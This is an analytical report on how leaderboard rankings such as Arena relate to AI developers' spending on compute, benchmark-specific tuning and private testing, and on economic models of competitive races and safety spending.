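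In the memo, Altman made using user feedback better the top priority and gave an example of what this should achieve: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena." Few available statements by chief executives link a developer's priorities to its place on a leaderboard.

Even so, Arena was only one of OpenAI's worries. The code orange in October shows that its executives were already concerned about ChatGPT's growth before Gemini 3 was released. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Gemini had 650 million monthly users that month. Anthropic had also edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate customers. OpenAI also had to reassure investors, since it was counting on raising another $100 billion.

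Altman's later comments also suggest that he treated the leaderboard as an early warning that users might leave. When GPT-5.2 came out, he said Gemini 3 had had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared," as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after 'code red' push to counter Google's Gemini 3* (2025). OpenAI had already publicly lost its place on Arena by then, so he must have meant some other damage, most likely to ChatGPT's usage.

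OpenAI did most of the work on GPT-5.2 before the code red, although the release looks like a quick counterattack. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the model had been in the works for many months and that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing. Customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI would have finished it before the code red, as Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. The pressure may still have affected the date, since Schechner and colleagues report that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

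The code red is good evidence that B1 exists in some form, because a leader under threat did act. It is much weaker evidence of escalating spending, because the biggest financial commitments came before it and the measures in the memo mainly took resources from other projects. Those measures were also temporary. OpenAI can send its engineers back to Sora, whereas a college can't undo the construction of a dormitory. Altman said these episodes usually last six or eight weeks, according to Windows Central, and he expects them "once maybe twice a year," according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times*.

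OpenAI's next big change of direction resembled the code red, but a rival's product and revenue prompted it rather than a leaderboard. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Altman admitted that OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be," and the company began winding down side projects, this time including Sora, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Calcalist reports that Simo had told employees to treat Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call and win back developers and business customers.

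### Meta after Llama 4

Meta looks more like a college that builds. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a poorly received family of models. Later that year it set up a division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally recruited top researchers with enormous pay packages and promised the division "industry-leading levels of compute," according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

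Some of that computing power came from elsewhere in the company. In mid-2025, by outside estimates, Meta used about half of its AI chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI thinks a larger share now goes to its most advanced models. But Meta also added capacity by signing large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, although it already owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

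This matches B2 in the tuition model, except that the ranking's role is unclear. Meta cared enough about Arena to test private variants of its models there, but a poor reception includes much more than a leaderboard score. Researchers and software companies could try Llama 4 for themselves, and rivals had better products. Lost revenue is a less likely explanation, because Meta earned its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away. Meta's leaders may have concluded, without looking at a leaderboard, that they had a weak model in a technology they considered vital. No public document like Altman's memo shows whether the ranking influenced them.

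The hiring may be the most positional part of the episode. Few people have led the training of a top AI model, so Meta often hires them away from rivals. Goldman reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta or Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. The tuition model's assumption of a fixed pool fits this small group well. A large offer from one developer can force the others to pay more to keep their staff, even if nobody ends up with a better team.

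### The developer that pulled ahead spent faster

Anthropic has increased its spending on computing power faster than OpenAI while gaining ground on it, which suggests that falling behind is not what drives spending. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Over the same period, it overtook OpenAI in revenue.

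This could still be a kind of catching up under the matching rule, because Anthropic had far less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason. He said the company's rapid growth had greatly increased its need for computing power, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh in *AI*. That explanation is closer to R1, in which success brings in resources and the winner spends them.

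OpenAI's spending shows no obvious jump after the code red. The power capacity of its data centers roughly tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, and tripled again in 2025, to 1.9. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Yearly totals are too coarse to show whether losing first place in November 2025 led OpenAI to order more. New data centers also take time to build, so some of the cost of any extra orders might not appear until 2027 or later.

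### Did a more crowded leaderboard speed up spending?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Arena was becoming more crowded as this growth slowed, so the total does not support the idea that closer competition makes spending accelerate.

It doesn't refute the tuition model either. The matching rule predicts steady percentage growth, not acceleration, and 2023 was an unusual year to start from because ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chips. Chip production is also limited, so developers may have wanted to increase spending faster than they could.

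A bigger problem is that the leading AI developers probably didn't use most of the chips in these totals. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other uses, such as choosing which advertisements to show. The five could therefore be racing to outspend one another even while growth in the total slows.

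If two developers took turns aiming for 5% more computing power than each other, they would need about 19 moves, or one every three weeks, to produce a year's growth of 2.5 times. Leaderboards change that quickly, but data centers take longer to expand. Either developers aim for a much larger edge than the colleges in the model do, or most of the growth has other causes.

The trend looks different in dollars. The table shows capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, using figures from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The growth rates are calculated from Vanguard's totals, and the 2026 figure must include some estimates because the year isn't over.

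| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

This table could be read as evidence of a spending race, but the chip figures could be used to argue against one. The two series differ partly because capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and computers unrelated to AI. In 2023, total capital spending fell slightly while purchases of AI chips rose sharply, so companies were probably diverting money from other equipment. After that, buying more chips meant raising total capital spending.

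Analysts expect the growth to stop. Vanguard's figures are about $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028 and $1.1 trillion for 2029. Spending by two colleges following the matching rule would never level off like this. But recent forecasts have been far too low. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

A much better test would track what each developer orders in the months before and after a rival passes it. Developers rarely publish their orders, so outsiders can't run this test.

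### Other reasons to buy chips

Bigger models trained with more computing power have generally been better, so a developer has a reason to spend even if it has no rivals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The Arena leaderboard began only in 2023, so it can't have started this trend, just as the U.S. News rankings can't have started the rise in tuition, which was underway long before them. Other rankings are harder to rule out, because researchers were already competing on public tests such as the ImageNet image-recognition contest, which also began in 2010.

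Customer demand is probably the best explanation for the recent surge in spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world could supply is growing only three- to fourfold. Both estimates are rough, but the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, as one would expect in a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reports that record spending was still not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

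Some developers also supply computing power to their competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a race over facilities. In the tuition model, a college wouldn't lease its new dormitory to a rival it was trying to outbuild. Yet Google sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI was planning a large expansion of Colossus 2 at the same time, so it hadn't given up competing, but it evidently valued the rent more than the lead in facilities.

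Demand and rivalry can't be separated completely. Customers want the better model, and a developer that stops improving loses them, as the rapid decline in use of older models on OpenRouter shows. Developers that spend to keep those customers are responding to rivals, but they do so by improving the product, and they would keep spending even if there were no leaderboards.

Developers also increasingly use AI to do their own research, which needs computing power before customers see any result. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth can't last, since doubling monthly for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase, but it points to a reinforcing loop that the tuition model lacks, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Such a loop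 would give developers a strong reason to spend early, especially if they thought a rival might start one first.

Finally, the spending depends on willing lenders and shareholders. Capital spending at five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has been growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown about 23%. Epoch AI projected that capital spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. FactSet (2026) also reports large leasing deals. Without outside funding the companies would have had to slow down, though its availability doesn't explain why they want more chips. The pattern resembles Bowen's account of colleges, which spend whatever they can raise.

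### Who covers the deficits?

AI developers couldn't have covered their deficits by raising prices up to 5% a year, as the colleges in the tuition model do. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, before interest, taxes and some accounting charges, according to Epoch AI. To break even through price increases alone, Anthropic would have had to more than double its prices without losing any customers, which would have taken nearly 16 years at 5% a year.

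Investors covered the gap instead, betting that revenue would grow. The bet has gone well so far for Anthropic. In August 2026, its annualized revenue was more than $65 billion, and it was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing power, on top of its other costs. Customers eventually paid for much of the expansion, mainly by buying more rather than by paying higher prices.

Nothing stops the race in the tuition model, because students can always borrow more, but in AI, spending is limited by what investors think the eventual market is worth. When investors are optimistic, they can fund years of losses at once, so spending can rise much faster than 5% price increases would allow. If they lose confidence, funding can disappear within months.

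Raman and colleagues use a theoretical example to show how constant overtaking can coexist with a limit. Two developers each choose how much to invest, and each unit costs *α*. Winning is worth 1, and the chance of winning depends on the difference in investment, where *τ* measures how sharply the judges respond to a small lead. If the two invest equally, a small increase by one developer raises its chance of winning by *τ*/4 per unit and costs *α* per unit. Whenever *τ* is greater than 4*α*, both want to invest slightly more than the other.

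One developer can't keep a lead either. If it invests *x* and its rival invests nothing, the rival does better by investing 2*x*. So no pair of investments is stable, and the two would keep overtaking each other. But neither would invest more than 1/*α*, because the cost would then exceed the prize. A leaderboard whose audience cares only about first place makes *τ* very large, which encourages overtaking but doesn't raise this limit. In practice, investors' expectations set the limit, and those have been rising.

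The limit also tightens for a developer that falls behind. In the tuition model, the second-place college can always borrow for its next building, but an AI developer in second place has to persuade investors that it will recover, just when it most wants to spend. Schechner and colleagues wrote during the code red that if OpenAI kept losing ground, it might be unable to pay for the computing contracts it had signed. Axios reported that by April 2026, OpenAI's heavy spending was reducing demand for its shares, while investors credited Anthropic with discipline. This makes B2 weaker and R2 stronger in AI than in the tuition model, at least for developers that depend on outside money.

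Google and Meta have profitable businesses to draw on, so they can keep competing after investors have tired of funding an independent developer, though their own shareholders may eventually object. Dropping out wouldn't end the costs for a developer like OpenAI, which signed its enormous infrastructure deals before the code red and would probably still owe a good part of that money.

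## Does the money buy better models or better scores?

AI developers' money buys both better models and better scores, but the part that buys only better scores seems to be small. In the tuition model, colleges compete on buildings because the index counts building space. The closest counterpart in AI is *benchmark-specific tuning*, training or selection that raises a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI models) more than its usefulness elsewhere. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of practice questions in a benchmark's format, or release whichever version Arena's voters like best.

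Such tuning is like a new dormitory, which can raise a college's rank without improving its teaching. Unlike a dormitory, though, tuning can be cheap, so it could make leaderboards misleading without adding much to developers' spending.

Tuning a model on the actual test questions is cheating, but tuning it on similar questions is more like a student taking practice exams. As Chen, Zhang and Hardt explain in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026), older benchmarks usually came with a fixed set of training data, so everyone prepared the same way. Most language-model benchmarks now supply only the test, and developers prepare however they like.

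### A race that can't settle down

Chen and colleagues treat a leaderboard as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed quality, which all the developers know but the leaderboard's operator doesn't. The operator chooses how to run the test. The developers then decide, all at the same time, how much to spend on benchmark-specific tuning, and each ends up with

profit = reward for its rank − cost of its tuning

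The game rests on three assumptions about scores. With equal tuning, the better model scores higher. More tuning raises a model's score by less and less, until the score levels off. As the target score rises, the extra tuning a weaker model needs to match a stronger one stays the same or grows.

In a Nash equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that the only possible equilibrium in this game is one where nobody tunes at all. It exists only if, for every developer below first place, overtaking the model directly above would cost at least as much as the higher rank is worth. They omit this condition from the abstract, where they state flatly that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. The proof also covers only developers who settle on a definite amount of tuning, not ones who choose the amount at random.

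An invented example with two developers shows why the competition can't settle. Without tuning, Developer A's model scores 70 and Developer B's scores 69. Tuning adds points according to this formula:

points added = 10 × spending/(spending + $10,000)

Spending $10,000 adds 5 points, spending $90,000 adds 9, and no amount adds 10. First place is worth $500,000 more than second, and A wins any tie.

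- If neither developer tunes, B can take first place for just over $1,100.
- If B does that, A can retake first place for a few dollars, and they can keep outbidding each other.
- B will never spend more than $500,000, which would bring its score to about 78.8. A can match that score for about $74,000. Once A has done so, B can't win at a profit and should spend nothing.
- If B spends nothing, A has wasted its $74,000, because it would have won anyway. A should spend nothing either, and then B can take first place for $1,100 again.

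Whatever the two developers choose, at least one of them would rather have chosen differently. But neither has a reason to spend more than $500,000, because the prize limits spending, as it does in Raman and colleagues' example.

Overtaking costs least when models are close together, as they often are at the top of leaderboards. Even a small reward to rank could then be enough to keep developers tuning. What counts is the gain from moving up one place, so a leaderboard that published tiers in place of ranks would mainly tempt the developers near a boundary. (One sentence in the paper blames the race on rewards that are too flat, but the theorem implies the opposite.)

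### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues recommend *tune-before-test*, in which the operator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before testing it. Because extra tuning helps less and less, a developer would have to spend far more under this method to gain another point.

Suppose the operator in the example gives each model $80,000 worth of tuning. A's score rises to about 78.9 and B's to 77.9. B's developer would have to spend another $810,000 to overtake A, which is more than first place is worth, so it doesn't try. A's developer has no reason to pay for more tuning either, and the better model stays in first place.

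Chen and colleagues tested the idea on five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, treating larger models as better. They used Winogrande, a benchmark that asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. Without any shared tuning, one model needed only 18 training steps (144 examples) to overtake the next larger one. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, overtaking would have taken at least 384,668 more. That estimate extends curves to more than 100 times the length of the training runs they are based on, so only the general conclusion that overtaking became much harder deserves much trust.

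The method requires the operator to pay for the tuning and get permission to train each model, which developers that keep their models secret might refuse. The game treats each model's quality as fixed, but if tuning no longer improved their rankings, real developers could spend the money on better underlying models instead. The ranking would become more accurate, but total spending might rise, since general improvements usually cost more than practice for one test.

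### How developers can tune for Arena

Arena's visitors write their own questions, so developers have no fixed list to practice on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can still tune their models for Arena. Its evidence covers about 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, work at Cohere, which has models competing on Arena.

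A developer can tune for Arena by privately testing several unreleased versions of a model there under codenames, then releasing the one that scores best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The highest-scoring version is probably one of the better ones, but luck probably raised its score too.

Singh and colleagues tested how much luck matters by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations suggest larger gains from private testing, but the paper reports these inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

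Llama 4 is the clearest case of benchmark-specific tuning. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena then added the downloadable version.

Developers can also use Arena's data to tune their models for it. They receive many of the requests that visitors send to their models, so a developer whose models appear more often gets more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. Old requests are useful for tuning because visitors repeat one another. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

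To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. Each got the same amount of training, but with a different share of data from Arena. Another AI model then compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

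| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while academic knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't improve. That looks like benchmark-specific tuning, but MMLU is a narrow measure of usefulness. Training on real people's requests could make a chatbot more helpful in ways that a multiple-choice test can't detect. Either tuning or better models could also explain why developers tend to improve most where they trail.

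### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Open models get only a small share of the data | They account for 40.9%; the critics left out models such as Llama |
| Private testing can add 100 points | That number comes from a simulation with arbitrary assumptions. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive |
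| Identical copies get different scores | The difference is within the margin of error |
| Large developers get special treatment | Any developer can test as many versions as Arena has room for, and Cohere tested more than OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | Arena published it in March 2024 |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge, not Arena and its human voters |
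| Arena shows large developers' models more often | It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience |

The disagreement about open models is mostly about how to classify them. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which received another 8.9% of the data. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

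Arena is right that the 112% gain came from a different test, ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation doesn't show that a model trained specifically on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

Even the 11-point boost that Arena itself estimates from private testing could matter. In November 2026, only 7 points separated first place from second on its text leaderboard, so that boost could have put the second model first until enough new votes came in. The policy may also have been less clear than Arena suggests, since in the same reply Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several versions.

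LMArena also argued that any large gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true to the extent that Arena's voters like the same things as other users. New votes correct for a lucky score, but a model that suits the tastes of Arena's voters in particular would keep its high score however many of them voted.

### What Arena has changed

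Arena has since made its leaderboard easier to check. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena began listing retired models publicly in June 2025, and in July it committed to sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard. That month it also strengthened its filter for repeated requests, which removes about 10% of votes, and improved how it adjusts scores for how often each model appears. In September it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested privately before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive.

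After the trouble with Llama 4, Arena also tightened its rules on which version of a model a developer can enter. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

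But Arena didn't adopt the two changes that would have restricted private testing most. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The April 2026 policy still lets developers test several versions, see the scores privately and withdraw any versions they don't like. Arena also still gives them conversation data to help improve their models. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these rules.

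### Entering the same model twice

A developer can also improve its chances without private testing by publicly entering several copies of one model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can help even if voters are honest and Arena's statistical method is exactly right. Each copy gets a different set of votes, so each is another chance at a lucky score.

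If *n* developers have equally good models and one of them enters *k* copies while the others enter one each, its chance of having the top entry is

*k*/(*k* + *n* − 1)

If one of ten developers enters five copies of its model, its chance of ranking first rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%. If all ten do the same, each is back to 10%, but the leaderboard has 50 entries. This competition is almost purely positional, though it costs very little.

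Hays and colleagues simulated the effect using Arena's scores from January 1, 2026. Some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models, where luck matters more.

Under a proposed remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer also submits a ranking of its own models, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies before seeing their scores. If it had put the copy that scored 1,052 first, the luckier copy's score would have dropped from 1,069 to 1,052. Cohere would have benefited from the luckier copy only by guessing correctly which one it would be, so entering both would have been no better on average than entering one.

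### Where points are cheapest

Benchmarks can also influence what kind of training developers pay for. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a principal–agent model from economics, in which one party sets the rewards and another decides how to earn them. Here the benchmark's designer decides how much each question counts, and a developer spends its money where points are cheapest.

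The paper estimates these costs for small models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each is the cost of raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 100%, assuming each additional dollar helps equally.

| Cheapest way to improve | Share of questions | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | 35.4% | $104,000 |
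| Pretraining on large amounts of general text | 14.3% | $250,000 |

If every question counts equally, developers have a reason to concentrate on the ones that fine-tuning can help a model answer. These figures suggest that a developer can often raise its score this way without paying for much more pretraining, at least with a small model. Fine-tuning can also make a model more useful, so the gains aren't always specific to the benchmark.

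Haupt and colleagues also work out how much each question should count. In the simplest case, with a single question, its best weight is

*v* = *w* · *x*/(*x* + *r* · *s*)

where *w* is the question's value to society, *x* is how easily developers can improve on it, *s* is how much luck affects the result, and *r* is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. If *w* is 10, *x* is 4 and *r* · *s* is 1, the weight should be 8. If luck matters four times as much, it should be only 5. A benchmark that counts every question equally ignores these differences.

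The main version of the model has only one developer, but the formula keeps the same form when the model is extended to two developers competing in a contest. A contest could also duplicate effort, since both developers might pay for the same tuning when only one can win. If the tuning makes models more useful, users at least get two better models, but if it is only practice for a test, the loser's spending achieves almost nothing.

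### How much could developers be spending on rank?

What developers pay for evaluations is the easiest spending to identify. Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, eight months after it launched its paid service, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this was more than three times the December figure. *Design Arena*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that a smaller competitor had reached $60 million in annualized revenue by July, mostly from private evaluations for leading developers.

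Arena charges customers by usage, so its revenue depends on how actively developers test and release models, as Sacra notes. Arena therefore benefits when developers compete harder, whereas the ranking agency in the tuition model has no financial stake in the competition.

Developers spend far more on training data. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts annualized revenue at $2 billion for Mercor and $1.5 billion for Scale AI, which both supply people who write and check training material.

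| Company | Estimated annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Arena | $0.10 billion |
| Design Arena | $0.06 billion |
| Mercor | $2.00 billion |
| Scale AI | $1.50 billion |
| Total | $3.66 billion |

By comparison, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year by the third quarter. The total in the table is about 4% of their combined $90 billion, and the two evaluation companies alone come to less than 0.2%.

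The 4% overstates how much these companies' customers spend on chasing scores, because much of the data they buy teaches models useful skills. Some of the customers are also neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. But the table leaves out other data suppliers, the staff who do the tuning, and practice environments (simulated websites, offices or coding projects where models rehearse tasks). Doubling the total to allow for these would bring it to about 8%, and only part of that would be spent on improving rank.

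The biggest unknown is how much of the $90 billion goes to benchmark-specific tuning, since tuning uses computing power too. If a tenth did, that would be another $9 billion a year wasted. By comparison, OpenAI's annual spending on computing power was set to rise by about $33 billion in 2026 alone. It is hard to believe that tuning explains most of that increase when developers are short of computing power for their paying customers.

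*Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) calls raising scores "expensive," although developers have a clear method for doing it. A few billion dollars is expensive for most companies. Tuning could also take up a larger share of the budget at a small developer, which can't afford to compete on pretraining but might be able to pay for a few more benchmark points.

These estimates cover only money that developers spend directly on scores. A developer could also respond to a disappointing score by training a larger model, which could cost billions of dollars. That money would be recorded as ordinary spending on computing power, and users would probably get a better model for it.

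## What happens to spending on safety?

The published figures are too poor to show whether competition has reduced what AI developers spend on safety, meaning testing models for dangerous abilities, finding out why they misbehave and building safeguards. Economic theory and one experiment suggest that rivalry can make developers less careful, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause. If competition does limit safety work, it is more likely to reduce the time available for it than the money.

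### Why dormitories never squeeze teaching

Pavlov and Katsamakas's model can't show ranked spending crowding out unranked spending, because its colleges never have to choose between the two. Tuition and loans cover the cost of competing on buildings, and colleges hire teachers according to teaching load, regardless of how much they have spent on dormitories.

Anyone who argues that leaderboards crowd out safety must also assume that money, computing power or time is limited. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for capability research (making its models more able), 45 for serving customers and 5 for safety. A rival moves ahead, and the developer decides it needs 55 units for capability research.

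| Where the extra 5 units come from | Capability | Customers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 55 | 45 | 5 |
| Customers | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| Customers and safety, in proportion | 55 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| Safety | 55 | 45 | 0 |

If the developer can buy more chips, safety work keeps what it had, although its share of the total falls from 5% to about 4.8%. If it can't, the effect on safety depends on which existing work the developer cuts. Paying customers complain as soon as a service slows down, so a manager under pressure might well cut safety work first.

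But developers would gain little by cutting such a small share. Ending all safety work would give capability research 10% more computing power. OpenAI's spending on computing power has recently grown by that much about every month.

A developer that skips six weeks of testing can release its model six weeks sooner, and spending more money can't always shorten a test. So developers in a race seem more likely to cut testing short than to close their safety teams.

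The definition of crowding out also matters. If a developer's budget triples while the share spent on safety halves, it still spends 50% more on safety than before. That might be plenty if the danger stays the same, but far too little if the danger grows with the budget.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task, and must split limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. With enough firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off on average. Giving every firm more resources always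 makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on how many firms there are.

### When would rivals slow down?

Two other recent models cover when competing developers would accept a delay for safety. Developers in these models can't choose how much to spend on safety, so the models are more relevant to time pressure than to spending.

The first, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three developers from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

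Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the total hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe, added up over the whole period). Let *V* be the reduction from one more month of delay. A competing developer accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *N* · *r* + *κ* · (*N* − 1) · *π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the gain from beating rivals. If one rule set the same pace for every developer, none could gain on the others, and the condition would reduce to *V* ≥ *r*.

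Gan uses three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. With these values, a competing developer will wait a month only if the delay reduces the hazard by at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the same delay. The competing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

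Gan took the 75% and the 18 months as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that the developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The comparison between racing and the common rule is therefore more informative than the absolute levels. Under a milder assumption, a 25% starting chance of catastrophe, a competing developer still demands 6.9 times as much safety for a month's delay as the rule requires.

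Gan doesn't discuss leaderboards, but they could raise *κ* if they led customers and investors to reward small leads more. In the model, doubling *κ* raises capability research to 95% of computing power, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Halving it lowers them to 8% and 49%. But the evidence on users suggests that the reward for rank is small, so any effect of leaderboards on *κ* may be small too.

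Gan also raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%, because the developers offset part of the extra safety by going faster. They put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. This is strange for a business, but customers bring in no money in this model. For the same reason, developers who could choose their own safety share would move customers' computing power into safety. The model therefore can't show developers cutting safety to serve paying customers.

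Restraint by one developer has much less effect here than one college's exit has in the tuition model. If one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the improvement the rule would bring. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to have a similarly limited effect. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

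The second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives more reason to hope for voluntary restraint. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's.

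In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. If two firms start with the same capability, and safety is at that same level, there are three possibilities.

| Rate of disaster | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They can race, but can't stay level with safety forever |
| *λ* between the two limits | Either race or stay level with safety |
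| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | They can stay level with safety, but can't both always race |

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a disaster rate of 0.3 is too low to restrain anyone. If safety research moves faster, at *g* = 0.9, the limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that can safely advance at 90% of full speed has little to gain from the last 10%. The same disaster rate is then high enough for restraint.

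Firms speed up when safety improves in both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's. The results seem to contradict each other because the models treat risk differently. Firms that stay level with safety face no risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Gan's developers remain in danger at any speed.

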